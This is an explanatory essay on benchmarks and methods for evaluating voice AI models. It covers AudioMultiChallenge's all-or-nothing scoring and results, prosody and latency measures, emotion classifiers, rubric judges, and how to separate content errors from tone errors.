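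Inference memory means using an earlier detail without being reminded of it. In one conversation, the user mentions buying "one of these cool things" while something buzzes in the background, and later asks how to use it. The reply has to identify a vibrating device, such as an electric toothbrush or razor. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did, while GPT Realtime suggested a face mister and Qwen3-Omni explained how to apply bug spray.

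Instruction retention means continuing to follow a rule. In one example, a user asks the model to respond to every question with a counterargument and a follow-up question, then asks two questions at once. None of the five models whose replies appear in the paper gave both for each question.

Self-coherence means staying consistent with earlier answers. If a model has told a hiker to eat 3,000 to 3,500 calories a day, its food list must still reach that total after the user replaces trail mix with apples. Voxtral's revised list came to about 2,100 calories, as its own reply stated.

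Voice editing means following a speaker's corrections, such as "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six". Typed requests rarely contain these, because people delete their mistakes before sending.

To find difficult conversations, the researchers used language models to search for ways to make two target models, GPT-4o Audio Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fail. One model planned a strategy, another wrote the user's lines, and a synthesiser spoke them. When a strategy worked, the first model turned it into a short guide. People then held their own unscripted conversations with one of the two targets, using such a guide in about 65% of attempts. They stopped when the target failed and wrote the criteria that a good reply would have met. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The selection may also put the two targets at a disadvantage, since every conversation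 includes a failure by one of them.

Each model receives the same history, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's as text, and only its final reply is scored. If models produced every turn themselves, an early answer might make the user's next recorded line irrelevant. But with a fixed history, a model never has to recover from its own mistakes, and the assistant's earlier turns contain correct examples to imitate. Gosai and colleagues suggest that this is why instruction retention held steady or improved in longer conversations. *Style Amnesia*, in which models produced all their own turns, found that requested styles faded.

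Each conversation has its own criteria, which cover only the ability it tests. Some criteria rule out content, such as any mention of leather products. Narrow criteria are easier to judge than overall quality, but a reply can pass even if it contains a false statement that no criterion covers.

OpenAI's o4-mini checks each criterion. The researchers excluded the models under test from judging, since a judge may favour its own answers. They report 93% agreement between o4-mini and people, and a kappa of 0.873 over the 1,712 criteria. Gemini's agreement with people in *S2S-Arena* was lower, but choosing the better of two spoken replies is less clear-cut than checking whether a text contains a date.

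### All-or-nothing scoring

A reply passes only if it meets every criterion. The main score is the average pass rate (APR), and a second measure, the average rubric score (ARS), gives partial credit:

$$\text{APR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{N_i} r_{ij} \qquad \text{ARS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} r_{ij}$$

N is the number of conversations, and Nᵢ is the number of criteria for conversation i. If the reply meets criterion j, r is 1; otherwise, it is 0. A reply that meets three of four criteria adds nothing to the pass rate and 0.75 to the sum used to calculate the rubric score.

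The two measures can be far apart. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rubric score of 82.54% but a pass rate of 54.65%. There are about 3.8 criteria per conversation, so if every criterion had the same chance of failure, independently of the others, the expected pass rate would be

$$0.825^{3.8} \approx 0.48$$

Most of the gap between 82.5% and 54.65% therefore comes from the scoring rule. The actual rate is higher than 48%, perhaps because failures cluster in the same replies. Variation in the number of criteria per conversation also raises the rate. If every conversation had four criteria, the expected rate would be 46%, but if half had two and half had six, it would be 50%.

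The rule suits tasks in which one mistake ruins the result, such as booking the right hotel for the wrong date. It is harsher on a reply that gives three good counterarguments but omits a question. It also makes a conversation with many criteria harder to pass, even if each criterion is easy. Siegel, writing for Scale AI, where the benchmark's researchers work, mistakenly reports the 54.7% as an average rubric score, which makes the best model look much worse than it was.

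The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If each verdict has a 93% chance of being right, all the verdicts for a conversation, 3.8 on average, will be right about 76% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the conversations could therefore have at least one wrong verdict, although a wrong verdict won't change the result if the reply fails on another criterion anyway.

In one voice-editing example, the scoring penalized a wrong weekday but not a missing one. A couple changes the dates and resort of a holiday several times, and the reply must give check-in as Friday 14 November and check-out as Monday 24 November. Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the right resort and check-in date, but failed the first criterion because it called the 14th a Thursday. GPT-4o Audio Preview passed that criterion, although its printed reply never mentions Friday. Gemini's mistake seems to be in calendar arithmetic, since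 it had followed the couple's corrections.

### Results from December 2025

Gosai and colleagues tested models that answered in text, models that answered in speech, and some that could do either. These are the results for six of them:

| System | Answers in | Pass rate | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Text | 54.65% | 82.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 46.90% | 78.91% |
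| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Text | 25.44% | 67.58% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Speech | 23.23% | 64.25% |
| GPT Realtime | Text | 23.45% | 65.95% |
| GPT Realtime | Speech | 20.35% | 63.03% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech | 24.34% | 63.43% |
| Kimi-Audio | Text | 13.72% | 48.36% |
| Kimi-Audio | Speech | 10.40% | 22.08% |

The best score, 54.65%, came from a model that answered in text, so it is not a speech-to-speech result. Among systems set to answer in speech, Qwen3-Omni scored highest, at 24.34%.

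The paper lists 117 conversations for self-coherence and 83 for voice editing, but its percentages fit only if these numbers are swapped. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 40.96% on self-coherence, which is 34 out of 83 and doesn't match any whole number out of 117. Its 49.57% on voice editing is 58 out of 117. The web page for Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard lists the two numbers correctly. The other two abilities are inference memory, with 132 conversations, and instruction retention, with 120.

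Voice editing had the lowest average pass rate, 17.99%, followed by inference memory with 21.55%. The paper describes these as averages for frontier models, but they cover all 20 tested configurations, including small open models that passed almost nothing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worst on self-coherence. Stronger models handled corrected details about as well as details that the user never changed. Voice editing may therefore be hard partly because the last turn usually asks for a summary of everything, which gives the model more to get wrong.

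In the 42 memory conversations where the key detail is a sound or a tone of voice, models' average rubric score was 36.5% lower, in relative terms, than for details stated in words. The length of these recordings made no clear difference, and Gosai and colleagues suspect that models often failed to recognise the sound in the first place.

The average pass rate for self-coherence fell from 33.3% in conversations with up to a minute of user speech to 20.0% in those with three to five minutes. The researchers attribute the drop to the longer audio, but they didn't present the same task at different lengths, so the longer conversations may simply have been more complicated.

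To see whether real speech was harder than synthetic speech, the researchers transcribed the users' recordings and had a synthesiser read the transcripts. They left out conversations that depended on sounds or interruptions. All seven models that answered in text did better with the synthetic voice, by about two percentage points on average. GPT Realtime gained the most, rising from 24.16% to 29.35%. Systems answering in speech did slightly worse, and the researchers don't have a firm explanation.

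### The cost of answering aloud

The paper tested four models in both forms, and all four did worse when they answered in speech. GPT Realtime's pass rate dropped from 23.45% to 20.35%, a difference of 14 conversations out of 452. The average for the four models fell from 19.36% to 16.76%.

According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, the benchmark grades only the text when a model produces both speech and text. Speech errors such as a mispronounced date therefore can't explain GPT Realtime's lower score. Its written answers must have been worse when it also had to speak them. This may be because models write shorter answers for speech. Gosai and colleagues found that models with longer replies tended to have higher rubric scores, but after reviewing the Gemini models' answers, they didn't think length was the main reason those models led.

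Kimi-Audio's rubric score fell by more than half when it spoke, but its pass rate fell only from 13.72% to 10.40%. If failures were independent, a rubric score of 22% would produce a pass rate below 1%, so its failures must have been heavily concentrated in some conversations. Some of its passes might also have been easy to get, since even an irrelevant reply can satisfy a criterion that only forbids mentioning leather.

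A newer model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, reversed the pattern. In April 2026, Scale Labs listed it at 34.73% in speech and 29.87% in text. Each figure has a margin of error of more than four points, so the advantage for speech is uncertain, but answering aloud does not always lower the score.

### The leaderboard since then

By autumn 2026, the top three systems on the overall Scale Labs leaderboard were Gemini 3.8 Flash with 60.40%, Salesforce's Launa Omni 1 with 59.69% and Gemini 4 Argon with 58.41%. Their margins of error are more than four points, so their order is uncertain. The conference version that Gosai and colleagues published in July 2026 still gives 54.65% as the highest score.

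Among systems that answer in speech, GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting scored highest, with 48.45%, followed by tml-interaction-small with 43.36%. A separate entry for GPT-Realtime-2, with no setting listed, scored 37.61%. The best speech result has doubled since December 2025 but is still about 12 points behind the best overall result.

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 13.8% higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5. The leaderboard scores are 48.45% and 34.73%, so the 13.8% refers to percentage points. The relative improvement is about 40%.

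Extra reasoning also takes time, which the benchmark doesn't measure. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news article from May 2026, GPT-Realtime-2 starts speaking after 1.12 seconds with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds with high reasoning. The high setting is one step below the one that scored 48.45%. A caller may find the model worse to talk to at a slower setting, even if its answers are better.

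### Why cascades do well

A cascade works from text, so a text grader misses much of what the cascade does badly. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of models that accept audio, compared 14 such models with three simpler baselines. One baseline, which used GPT-4o-mini to transcribe the audio and GPT-4o to answer, came sixth out of 17.

Gosai and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, giving several text models a Whisper transcript of the user's speech. On the 385 conversations without vital sounds or interruptions, GPT-5 passed 51.17% from the transcript. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 55.58% from the audio and 49.87% from the transcript, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did better from the transcript (45.71%) than from the audio (41.56%). For requests that depend on words, a strong language model reading a transcript can therefore beat a weaker one that receives the audio.

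The other 67 conversations should be harder for a cascade. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's pass rate fell from 49.25% to 34.33%, a difference of ten conversations, when it had only the transcript. GPT-5 still passed 24 conversations (35.82%). The researchers suggest that strong reasoning models may infer some sounds and emotions from the surrounding words. That is plausible, but GPT-5 could have reached its score without correctly inferring any sound. Only 42 of the 67 conversations test memory for a sound or tone. The other 25 were in the group because of interruptions or side conversations, which a transcript can often capture.

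### Limits and uses

Gosai and colleagues acknowledge a key limitation, that their "evaluation does not operate directly on raw audio outputs". A text grader couldn't check a requirement to whisper, for example, so rubrics for the voice need a judge that receives the audio. This can matter a lot. Qwen3-Omni led the systems answering in speech in December 2025, but in Voice Showdown, Scale Labs' arena where users choose between models, almost all the complaints about it concerned the speech it generated.

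A text grader can also give high scores to answers that would be tedious to hear. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered the toothbrush question with a numbered list and bold text. A user could skim the list on a screen but would have to listen to all of it over the phone.

Still, grading text is cheaper than grading audio. For GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI charges $32 per million tokens of audio input and $4 per million tokens of text input. Text grading is also easy to repeat, because a researcher can save the replies and grade them again with a better judge or a corrected rubric. If a grader fails a reply for giving the wrong date, anyone can check that decision by reading the reply.

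For many tasks, the words matter most. A recipe for someone with a nut allergy must not contain nuts, regardless of how the voice sounds. A text grader can check that requirement in every reply, so researchers can reserve human listeners for questions that require hearing the audio. If the only transcript available is the model's own text, researchers can also have people check it against the audio for a sample of replies, starting with those that contain numbers, names or the word "not".

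## Scoring the delivery: acoustic measures, classifiers and rubrics

The simplest way to score how a reply sounds is to measure the sound wave. Evaluators can also use a classifier to label the emotion in the voice, or have a person or an audio model use a rubric to judge whether the voice did what it should. Methods that involve more interpretation come closer to measuring whether the voice suited the user, but their scores also depend more on the person or model interpreting the audio.

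### Loudness, pace and pitch

Software can measure pace in several ways, and the differences matter. Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, use three figures:

$$\text{speech rate} = \frac{60W}{T} \qquad \text{articulation rate} = \frac{60W}{T-P} \qquad \text{pause ratio} = \frac{P}{T}$$

W is the number of words, T the length of the speech in seconds, and P the total length of the pauses, counting only gaps of at least 0.2 seconds. A 40-word reply that lasts 15 seconds, including 3 seconds of pauses, has a speech rate of 160 words per minute, an articulation rate of 200 words per minute and a pause ratio of 0.2. If the same 40 words fill the 15 seconds without a pause, the speech rate is unchanged but the words are spoken more slowly. A caller writing down a phone number would much prefer the version with pauses.

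Hallur and colleagues measure average pitch and the variation around it, leaving out the highest and lowest 10% of values to limit the effect of tracking errors. Loudness is harder to compare because the level in a file depends on the recording settings as well as the voice. *Style Amnesia* avoids this problem by comparing each system's loudness with that of its own normal reading.

Hallur and colleagues compare these numbers with those from Seamless Interaction, a collection of more than 4,000 hours of two-person conversation in English. Its median speech rate is 176 words per minute, half the recordings fall between 156 and 196, and pauses take up about a quarter of the time. An evaluator measures a system's reply, picks a comparable group of human recordings, and flags any value below the group's 5th percentile or above its 95th.

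About 10% of human recordings should be flagged on any one measure. When Hallur and colleagues compared each recording with the full pool, they flagged 21.11% of those with the lowest arousal (how excited or activated a voice sounds) for pitch variation. The rate fell to 10.16% when they compared these recordings only with others of low arousal. A rate near 10% can still hide a problem. The pooled comparison flagged 9.88% of male voices for average pitch, but almost all of them for being too low.

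Matching recordings by arousal can hide a voice that doesn't suit the user. In this collection, a model estimated arousal from the recording itself. If an evaluator chose the comparison group for a system's reply the same way, the radio-advertisement voice that answered the woman whose dog had died would be compared with excited speakers and might seem normal. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to choose the group based on the caller's situation, which means deciding beforehand how excited a suitable voice should be.

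Short replies are also difficult to measure. Hallur and colleagues measured pace only in stretches of speech longer than 12.1 seconds, because estimates take about that long to stabilize. At the median rate, a stretch of that length contains about 35 words, and the bank's answer to the widower has 16. They present the method as a plausibility check and have not yet linked its flags to what listeners notice.

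### When the reply starts

In a live conversation, an answer can also come too late or too early. *SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang et al., 2026) uses 5,419 dialogues cut from Seamless Interaction, each with some earlier conversation, a question and the answer a person gave. A system receives the audio up to the end of the question and answers aloud, and the human answer serves as the reference.

People took 742 milliseconds on average to start answering, while the seven systems took 959 to 2,724 milliseconds. Most systems never interrupted, but GPT-Realtime-2 began before the speaker had finished in 23.6% of dialogues, and Mini-Omni, a small model from 2024, did so in 58.1%. When they interrupted, GPT-Realtime-2 overlapped with the speaker for 431 milliseconds on average and Mini-Omni for 1,243 milliseconds.

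The average delay excludes interruptions, so it omits the fastest answers of a system that often starts too soon. This exclusion may partly explain why the human average is so much longer than the roughly 200 milliseconds that *TurnBench* (Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues) gives as the typical gap between turns. People may also have needed time to think about some of the questions.

Thebaud and colleagues add a score for natural turn-taking. A model trained on human dialogues predicts who will be speaking at each moment, and timing to which it assigns a low probability counts as unnatural. Several recent systems scored slightly higher than the human answers. Their timing was therefore more typical, but that isn't always better, since a person who has just received bad news may appreciate a pause before the answer.

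### What an emotion label leaves out

An emotion classifier gives a recording a probability for each emotion on a fixed list. *WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 17,577 items, uses seven labels: neutral, happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted and fearful. It has no label for sympathy or reassurance. A classifier with these labels would probably score the low, unhurried voice that suited the man who had missed his train as neutral, and would probably score a bored voice the same way.

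Even a correct label such as "sad" is weak evidence that a delivery is appropriate. An assistant can say "I'm sorry about your dog" with a quiet sadness that comforts the caller, or so tearfully that she ends up consoling the assistant. "Sad" is the correct label for both deliveries, since it doesn't record how strong the emotion is. The classifier also has no information about what the caller said or how she said it.

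Benchmarks therefore add a rule that turns emotion labels into judgements of appropriateness. *VocalBench-zh* uses ratings of how well each emotion suits each query, so the quality of its score depends on those ratings as much as on the classifier. Thebaud and colleagues instead use a trained model that scores how natural an exchange is, based on the emotions of the question and answer, the situation and the relationship between the speakers. In earlier tests on real and simulated conversations, the model distinguished natural from unnatural exchanges with 97.01% accuracy. Thebaud and colleagues still advise interpreting its scores only in comparison with those of the human answers.

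A system's score can also vary greatly with what assigns the emotion labels. In *WavBench*, Gemini 3 Pro judged that Qwen3-Omni produced the requested emotion in 90.04% of replies. In *VocalBench-zh*, where a classifier assigned the labels, Qwen3-Omni followed only 10 of 50 such instructions. The tests also differ in language, and *VocalBench-zh* requires the model to repeat a sentence exactly, whereas in *WavBench* the model chooses its own words, so Gemini may have recognised some of the happiness from cheerful wording.

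### What four rubrics reward

For ordinary dialogue, in which the user doesn't ask for a particular tone, Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the recorded reply and the name of an emotion, and had it score from 1 to 10 how closely the voice matched that emotion. A 10 is an exact match, a 6 means the voice doesn't contradict the emotion, and a 2 means it doesn't express the emotion at all. They scored the words with a separate prompt.

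This rubric rewards resemblance to a label, so its scores are valid only if the label is right. In the prompt that Li and colleagues used to generate dialogues, the "appropriate label" is the emotion that the user's words should imply. If the judge then uses that label, it applies the mirroring standard in its crudest form, and the best reply to an angry user is an angry one.

The averages are also hard to reconcile with the scale. In four-turn dialogues, the five systems' voices scored between 1.04 and 1.25, below the lowest level the prompt describes. In single exchanges, their words scored between 1.12 and 2.43, although the prompt defines a 2 as text with grammatical errors and unclear meaning, and GPT-4o Audio is unlikely to write that badly. Li and colleagues conclude that systems lose the right style over several turns, but the unexplained low scores make the size of that effect uncertain.

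*Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system can say a given sentence in a given style. A reply that omits or adds any words scores 1, regardless of delivery. A reply with the right words scores 2 if it has none of the requested style elements, 3 if it has fewer than half, 4 if it has more than half and 5 if it has them all.

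One example sentence is "Oh, great. Because that's exactly what we needed right now—another disaster." The speaker should sound sarcastic, draw out "Oh", stress "exactly", pause before "another disaster" and speak fairly fast. A reading that misses only the pause scores 4, and a flat one scores 2. A reading that leaves out the words "right now" scores 1, even if the delivery is perfect.

The rule can cause a delivery error to be scored as a wording error. When asked to sigh, some systems said the word "sigh" aloud, which adds a word and so scores lower than ignoring the instruction. The scale also has no score for meeting exactly half of an instruction. This happens when another item asks for a trembling voice and a frightened emotion, and the reading has only one of the two.

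*INSTRUCTTTSEVAL* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether speech synthesisers follow instructions about delivery, a question that also arises whenever a user tells an assistant how to speak. A recording is marked true if its main features, such as pitch, pace and emotion, agree with the instruction, and false if at least one key feature clearly conflicts with it. This rule is easy to apply, but a bland reading can pass as long as it doesn't clearly conflict with the instruction.

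The instructions come at three levels. The first specifies up to twelve features, the second describes the style freely, and the third gives only a role, such as someone phoning the emergency services to report an accident. Three people and Gemini judged 50 recordings per level in each of two languages, half of them paired with an instruction written for a different recording. Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% of cases at the first level, 79% at the second and 71% at the third. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so the kappas would be roughly 0.74, 0.58 and 0.42.

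The original recordings, taken from films and television, passed 67.2% of the English role-play items, while one of Google's synthesisers passed 80.1%. The higher score probably doesn't mean that the synthesiser outperformed the actors, because the roles may not have fitted the original performances. GPT-4o wrote each role from Gemini's description of the clip, without access to the audio. Huang and colleagues also warn that a Gemini judge may favour a Gemini voice.

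*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate dialogues from 1 to 5 on adequacy of content, coherence and naturalness of the voice. It uses these ratings only to filter its data, rejecting dialogues that score below 3 on content or coherence but setting no minimum for naturalness.

The scores come from a model trained on pairs of dialogues. In most pairs, one version is a human recording and the other is a synthetic voice saying the same words, and the human version always counts as better. The remaining pairs contrast conversational language with written-sounding language. The larger of the two trained models picked the right version in 96.61% of the voice pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 72.63% of them, though it was right in 98.8% of the pairs that differed in language.

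This model rewards a voice for resembling a human recording. If a person answered the grieving caller in a bored tone, the bored version would still count as correct. People don't reliably share this preference. Three raters heard 20 randomly chosen pairs and agreed with the official answer 76.7% of the time. That figure is rough because there were so few pairs, but a model that matches the official answer far more often than people do may be using differences that listeners don't notice or don't mind. Lu and colleagues also found that good replies from scripted recordings scored lower than good replies from spontaneous ones, so scores are comparable only within one kind of recording.

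Emotion is only one part of how a speaker treats someone. Thebaud and colleagues use an audio-model judge to rate ten aspects of stance: politeness, empathy, warmth, calmness, deference, sociability, organisation, focus, honesty and disinhibition. In earlier tests, the judge had an average AUROC of 0.83, which means that given a warm clip and a cold one, for example, it rates the warm one higher about 83% of the time.

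The benchmark then reports how often an answer has the same stance as the question, a more positive one or a more negative one. A calm answer to a furious question counts as more positive rather than matching, so a high matching rate is not good in itself and is more useful when compared with the rate for human answers. The systems came across as less focused than people, and Thebaud and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the systems were slower to start.

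### Chiang and colleagues' test of two judges

Chiang and colleagues tested whether audio models could replace human listeners. They wrote 20 items like the sarcastic sentence above and gave them to four systems. Each system repeated the sentence normally first, then in the requested style in the next turn, because a single combined request had confused the systems in early trials.

A second task had 20 role-play situations, such as a couple on the night before one of them leaves for the army. The same system played both parts, and the judges heard up to a minute of the dialogue. A score of 1 means the system failed to play the roles, and 2 means the content was poor. Scores of 3 to 5 depend on how natural the voice sounds.

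Four native English speakers judged each task, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio, with nearly the same instructions. These are the average scores:

| System | Instructions: people | Gemini | GPT-4o | Role-play: people | Gemini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | – | – | – | 4.03 | 4.65 | 4.32 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.71 | 3.39 | 4.34 | 4.04 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.35 | 3.29 | 4.13 | 4.18 |
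| Step-Audio | 2.30 | 2.96 | 2.71 | 2.28 | 3.26 | 3.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.15 | 2.46 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 3.09 | 3.62 |

None of the systems, which are now old, could change pace within a sentence. To compare the judges, Chiang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of judges over the individual replies:

| Pair of judges | Voice instructions | Role-play style |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
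| A person and Gemini | 0.640 | 0.319 |
| A person and GPT-4o | 0.355 | 0.305 |

Gemini agreed with a human judge slightly more than another human judge did. However, its score combined five attempts, which removes some of the chance variation, while each person judged only once. It would be fairer to compare Gemini with the average of several people. In role-play, human judges agreed with each other at only 0.253, which suggests they had little common idea of what a natural dialogue sounds like. A model can match that level of agreement without being a very useful judge.

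Gemini also gave higher role-play scores than people did, by an average of 0.62 to 0.98 points, but this difference doesn't affect the correlation.

The judges also decided whether each dialogue was likely to be a recording of real people. Human listeners classified 95% of the real recordings as likely real, compared with 51% of GPT-4o Audio's dialogues and 43% of GPT-4o mini Audio's. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified 96% of GPT-4o mini Audio's dialogues as likely real. Chiang and colleagues needed a gap between turns because some systems had only one voice for both parts, but the two seconds of silence they added may have revealed that some dialogues were generated.

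### MTalk-Bench's two rankings

Du and colleagues used both pairwise and rubric scoring in *MTalk-Bench*, whose conversations test how models handle meaning, paralinguistic information or background sound. Some of the rubric's criteria, such as relevance, apply to every reply. Others, such as clear emotion, apply to one of the three areas, and the rest are specific to the conversation. A language model drafted the conversation-specific criteria, and people corrected them.

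The researchers kept 1,602 of 1,912 human comparisons and 1,599 of 2,160 human rubric ratings after quality checks. They also included answers spoken by people. These are the results for paralinguistic information, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubric scores in the last column:

| System | People, pairwise | People, rubric | Gemini, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-Chat | 1054 | 70.20 | 55.64 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 1044 | 78.83 | 47.59 |
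| Doubao | 1038 | 77.06 | 60.31 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1029 | 73.75 | 64.34 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1011 | 75.45 | 57.43 |
| Human speakers | 981 | 61.49 | 50.06 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 980 | 57.11 | 51.07 |
| Kimi-Audio | 978 | 50.10 | 60.62 |
| VITA-Audio | 973 | 67.50 | 55.89 |
| Moshi | 970 | 46.58 | 32.15 |
| AnyGPT | 941 | 37.39 | 11.94 |

Step-Audio-Chat came first in the pairwise ranking but fifth on the rubric, and VITA-Audio rose from ninth to sixth. The two human rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.85 in this area and 0.91 for all three areas together. Du and colleagues reasonably call the rankings broadly consistent, but each has a different system in first place.

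Part of the disagreement is probably noise. Each entry had only about 100 paralinguistic comparisons and 50 rubric ratings. Step-Audio-Chat's 25-point lead over GPT-4o Realtime implies it should win only 54% of their matches. Du and colleagues found that when two systems were close, further comparisons did little to show which was better. The methods also measure different things. The rubric weights every criterion equally, while a listener choosing between two replies can base the choice on a single pleasing or irritating moment.

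Five systems ranked above the human speakers in the pairwise comparisons, and six scored above them on the rubric. This casts doubt on both methods, because people should score well on sounding human. The human answers may have been shorter or less thorough, which could have counted against them because listeners preferred the longer reply in 56.5% of comparisons. If so, the paralinguistic score depends partly on the words.

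Du and colleagues also removed criteria at random and recalculated the ranking 5,000 times for each number of criteria removed. The new rankings all correlated with the original at above 0.95, so no single criterion decided the order. This doesn't show that the criteria are good, because the ranking would be just as stable if most of them rewarded thorough answers.

Model judges agreed with people more when scoring with rubrics than in pairwise comparisons, where agreement fell sharply for systems of similar quality. Gemini agreed with people most overall. Its rubric rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.95 for meaning but only 0.42 for paralinguistic information. In the paralinguistic ranking, people put Qwen-Omni-Turbo first and Kimi-Audio ninth, while Gemini put Qwen-Omni-Turbo ninth and Kimi-Audio second.

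In another test, judges received a transcript with notes such as "[laughs]" instead of the recording. For non-verbal cues, the correlation with human judgements, which had been near zero in some cases, rose above 0.85 in many. But the judge no longer has to detect the laugh, so the result depends on whoever wrote the notes.

### Why rankings agree when single scores don't

Judges can disagree about most replies and still agree on which system is better, because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement. Suppose two judges share an impression of how good each system is, and everything else in their scores is independent chance. If their scores for single replies have a correlation of r, the expected correlation between their averages over n replies per system is

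$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

In Chiang and colleagues' role-play task, the correlation r between a person's and Gemini's scores for single dialogues was 0.319, and n was 20, so the formula gives 0.90. The actual correlation between people's and Gemini's average scores for the four systems was 0.98.

This works only if the systems' scores are far enough apart. For voice instructions, r was higher, at 0.640, but the average human scores for the three weaker systems were within 0.24 points of each other, less than the standard error of about 0.3 for an average over 20 items. Gemini ranked GPT-4o mini Audio last of the four systems, while people ranked it second, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.40.

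Averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference in taste. If a judge marks a certain voice down in every reply, the average will still be biased, however many replies are scored. Gemini's scores for Qwen-Omni-Turbo may be an example.

A company choosing a model to buy can rely on a judge's ranking if the gaps between models are large and the judge has no such bias. A developer who wants to find the replies that upset callers, or to train a model on the scores, needs agreement on individual replies.

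### Rewriting "sounds empathetic"

Listeners may disagree about individual replies because the criterion is vague. "Sounds empathetic" can mean gentle to one listener and emotional to another. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) replaces the similarly vague criterion of "naturalness" with ten yes-or-no questions, each with a stated condition for failure. For example, a recording fails on lexical stress if the speaker stresses the wrong syllable of a word.

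Three linguists applied these questions to 860 synthetic recordings, many with deliberate faults. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (like kappa, 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.821 for lexical stress and 0.707 for pace, but 0.596 for emotional appropriateness and 0.460 for expressiveness. The emotional faults were not subtle; in one recording, a euphoric voice announces that the speaker's beloved dog has died in his sleep. The figure for emotional appropriateness is based on only 46 recordings and covers only whether the voice suits its own words. Annotators would probably find it harder to agree on whether a voice suits another person's feelings.

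For the woman who needs to cancel her dead dog's appointment, "sounds empathetic" could become five criteria:

| Criterion | A reply that fails |
|---|---|
| The voice never sounds cheerful | The bright radio-advertisement voice |
| It sounds no more upset than the caller | A sobbing "I'm so sorry" |
| It is no faster than the caller's voice | A brisk recital of the website address |
| It pauses between the condolence and the instructions | "Sorry to hear that you can cancel by phone", in one breath |
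| The instructions are easy to follow by ear | A mumbled phone number |

With five separate criteria, two listeners can see where they disagree, and a developer can see what to fix. Software could check the pace and the pause. But a voice can meet all five criteria and still sound like someone reading from a card. A kind receptionist who talks fast and runs her sentences together would fail two of them, although the caller might like her best. If the criteria count equally, a reply whose only fault is sounding cheerful scores 80%, even though that fault is enough to make the caller hang up.

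The list also suits only this call. Someone phoning to register a new puppy should get a cheerful voice, so an evaluator has to decide again what empathy requires and write new criteria for each situation. A separately scored question for listeners, "Does this voice suit this caller?", is therefore worth adding. If a reply meets every criterion and listeners still say no, asking what bothered them may reveal a missing criterion.

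## Telling content errors from tone errors

A score of 2 out of 5 shows that a spoken reply failed, but not whether the words were wrong, the voice was wrong, or the two clashed. A developer needs to know which, because a wrong departure time and a chirpy voice may need different fixes, such as a stronger language model for the first and a warmer voice for the second.

Even when a judge gives separate scores for content and tone, the words can influence the tone score. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on recordings in which the words expressed one emotion and the voice another. The models relied mostly on the words.

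The voice can also affect judgements of other qualities. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) compared listeners' quality judgements with those of five automatic judges, using recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. Listeners preferred a sad version to a neutral one only 21.7% of the time, while the automatic judges did so 40.3% of the time on average. The judges slightly preferred happy versions to neutral ones (53.1%), but listeners did not (40.7%). A judge with that preference could favour a happy voice when it is inappropriate, such as in a reply to a caller whose dog has just died.

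Some evaluators try to keep content and tone scores separate by instructing the judge. *WavAlign* (2026) tells its judge to ignore the sound of the voice completely when scoring content, and *EchoChat* tells its judge not to lower either score because of the other. These instructions may not be enough. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Billa in which audio models followed the transcript over a contradicting voice even when told to trust the voice. It is safer to score content by giving the judge only a transcript, but isolating tone is harder because the words must be removed from the recording.

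### Four versions of one reply

Another approach is to vary the words and the voice separately and see how the overall score changes. Suppose the woman who needs to cancel her dog's appointment could get either of two replies. One says, "I'm sorry about your dog. You can cancel by phone or on the website." The other says, "No problem! Shall we book his next check-up?" A synthesiser speaks each reply once softly and once brightly, and listeners rate how well it suits her. These averages are invented:

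| | Soft voice | Bright voice |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting words | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Unfitting words | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Let y be the average score, with a first subscript of 1 for fitting words and a second of 1 for a fitting voice, and 0 otherwise. The effect of each part is its average benefit over the two versions of the other part:

$$E_{\text{words}} = \frac{(y_{11}-y_{01})+(y_{10}-y_{00})}{2} = \frac{2.8+1.0}{2} = 1.9$$

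$$E_{\text{voice}} = \frac{(y_{11}-y_{10})+(y_{01}-y_{00})}{2} = \frac{2.2+0.4}{2} = 1.3$$

The interaction measures how much the benefit of a good voice depends on the words:

$$I = (y_{11}-y_{10})-(y_{01}-y_{00}) = 2.2-0.4 = 1.8$$

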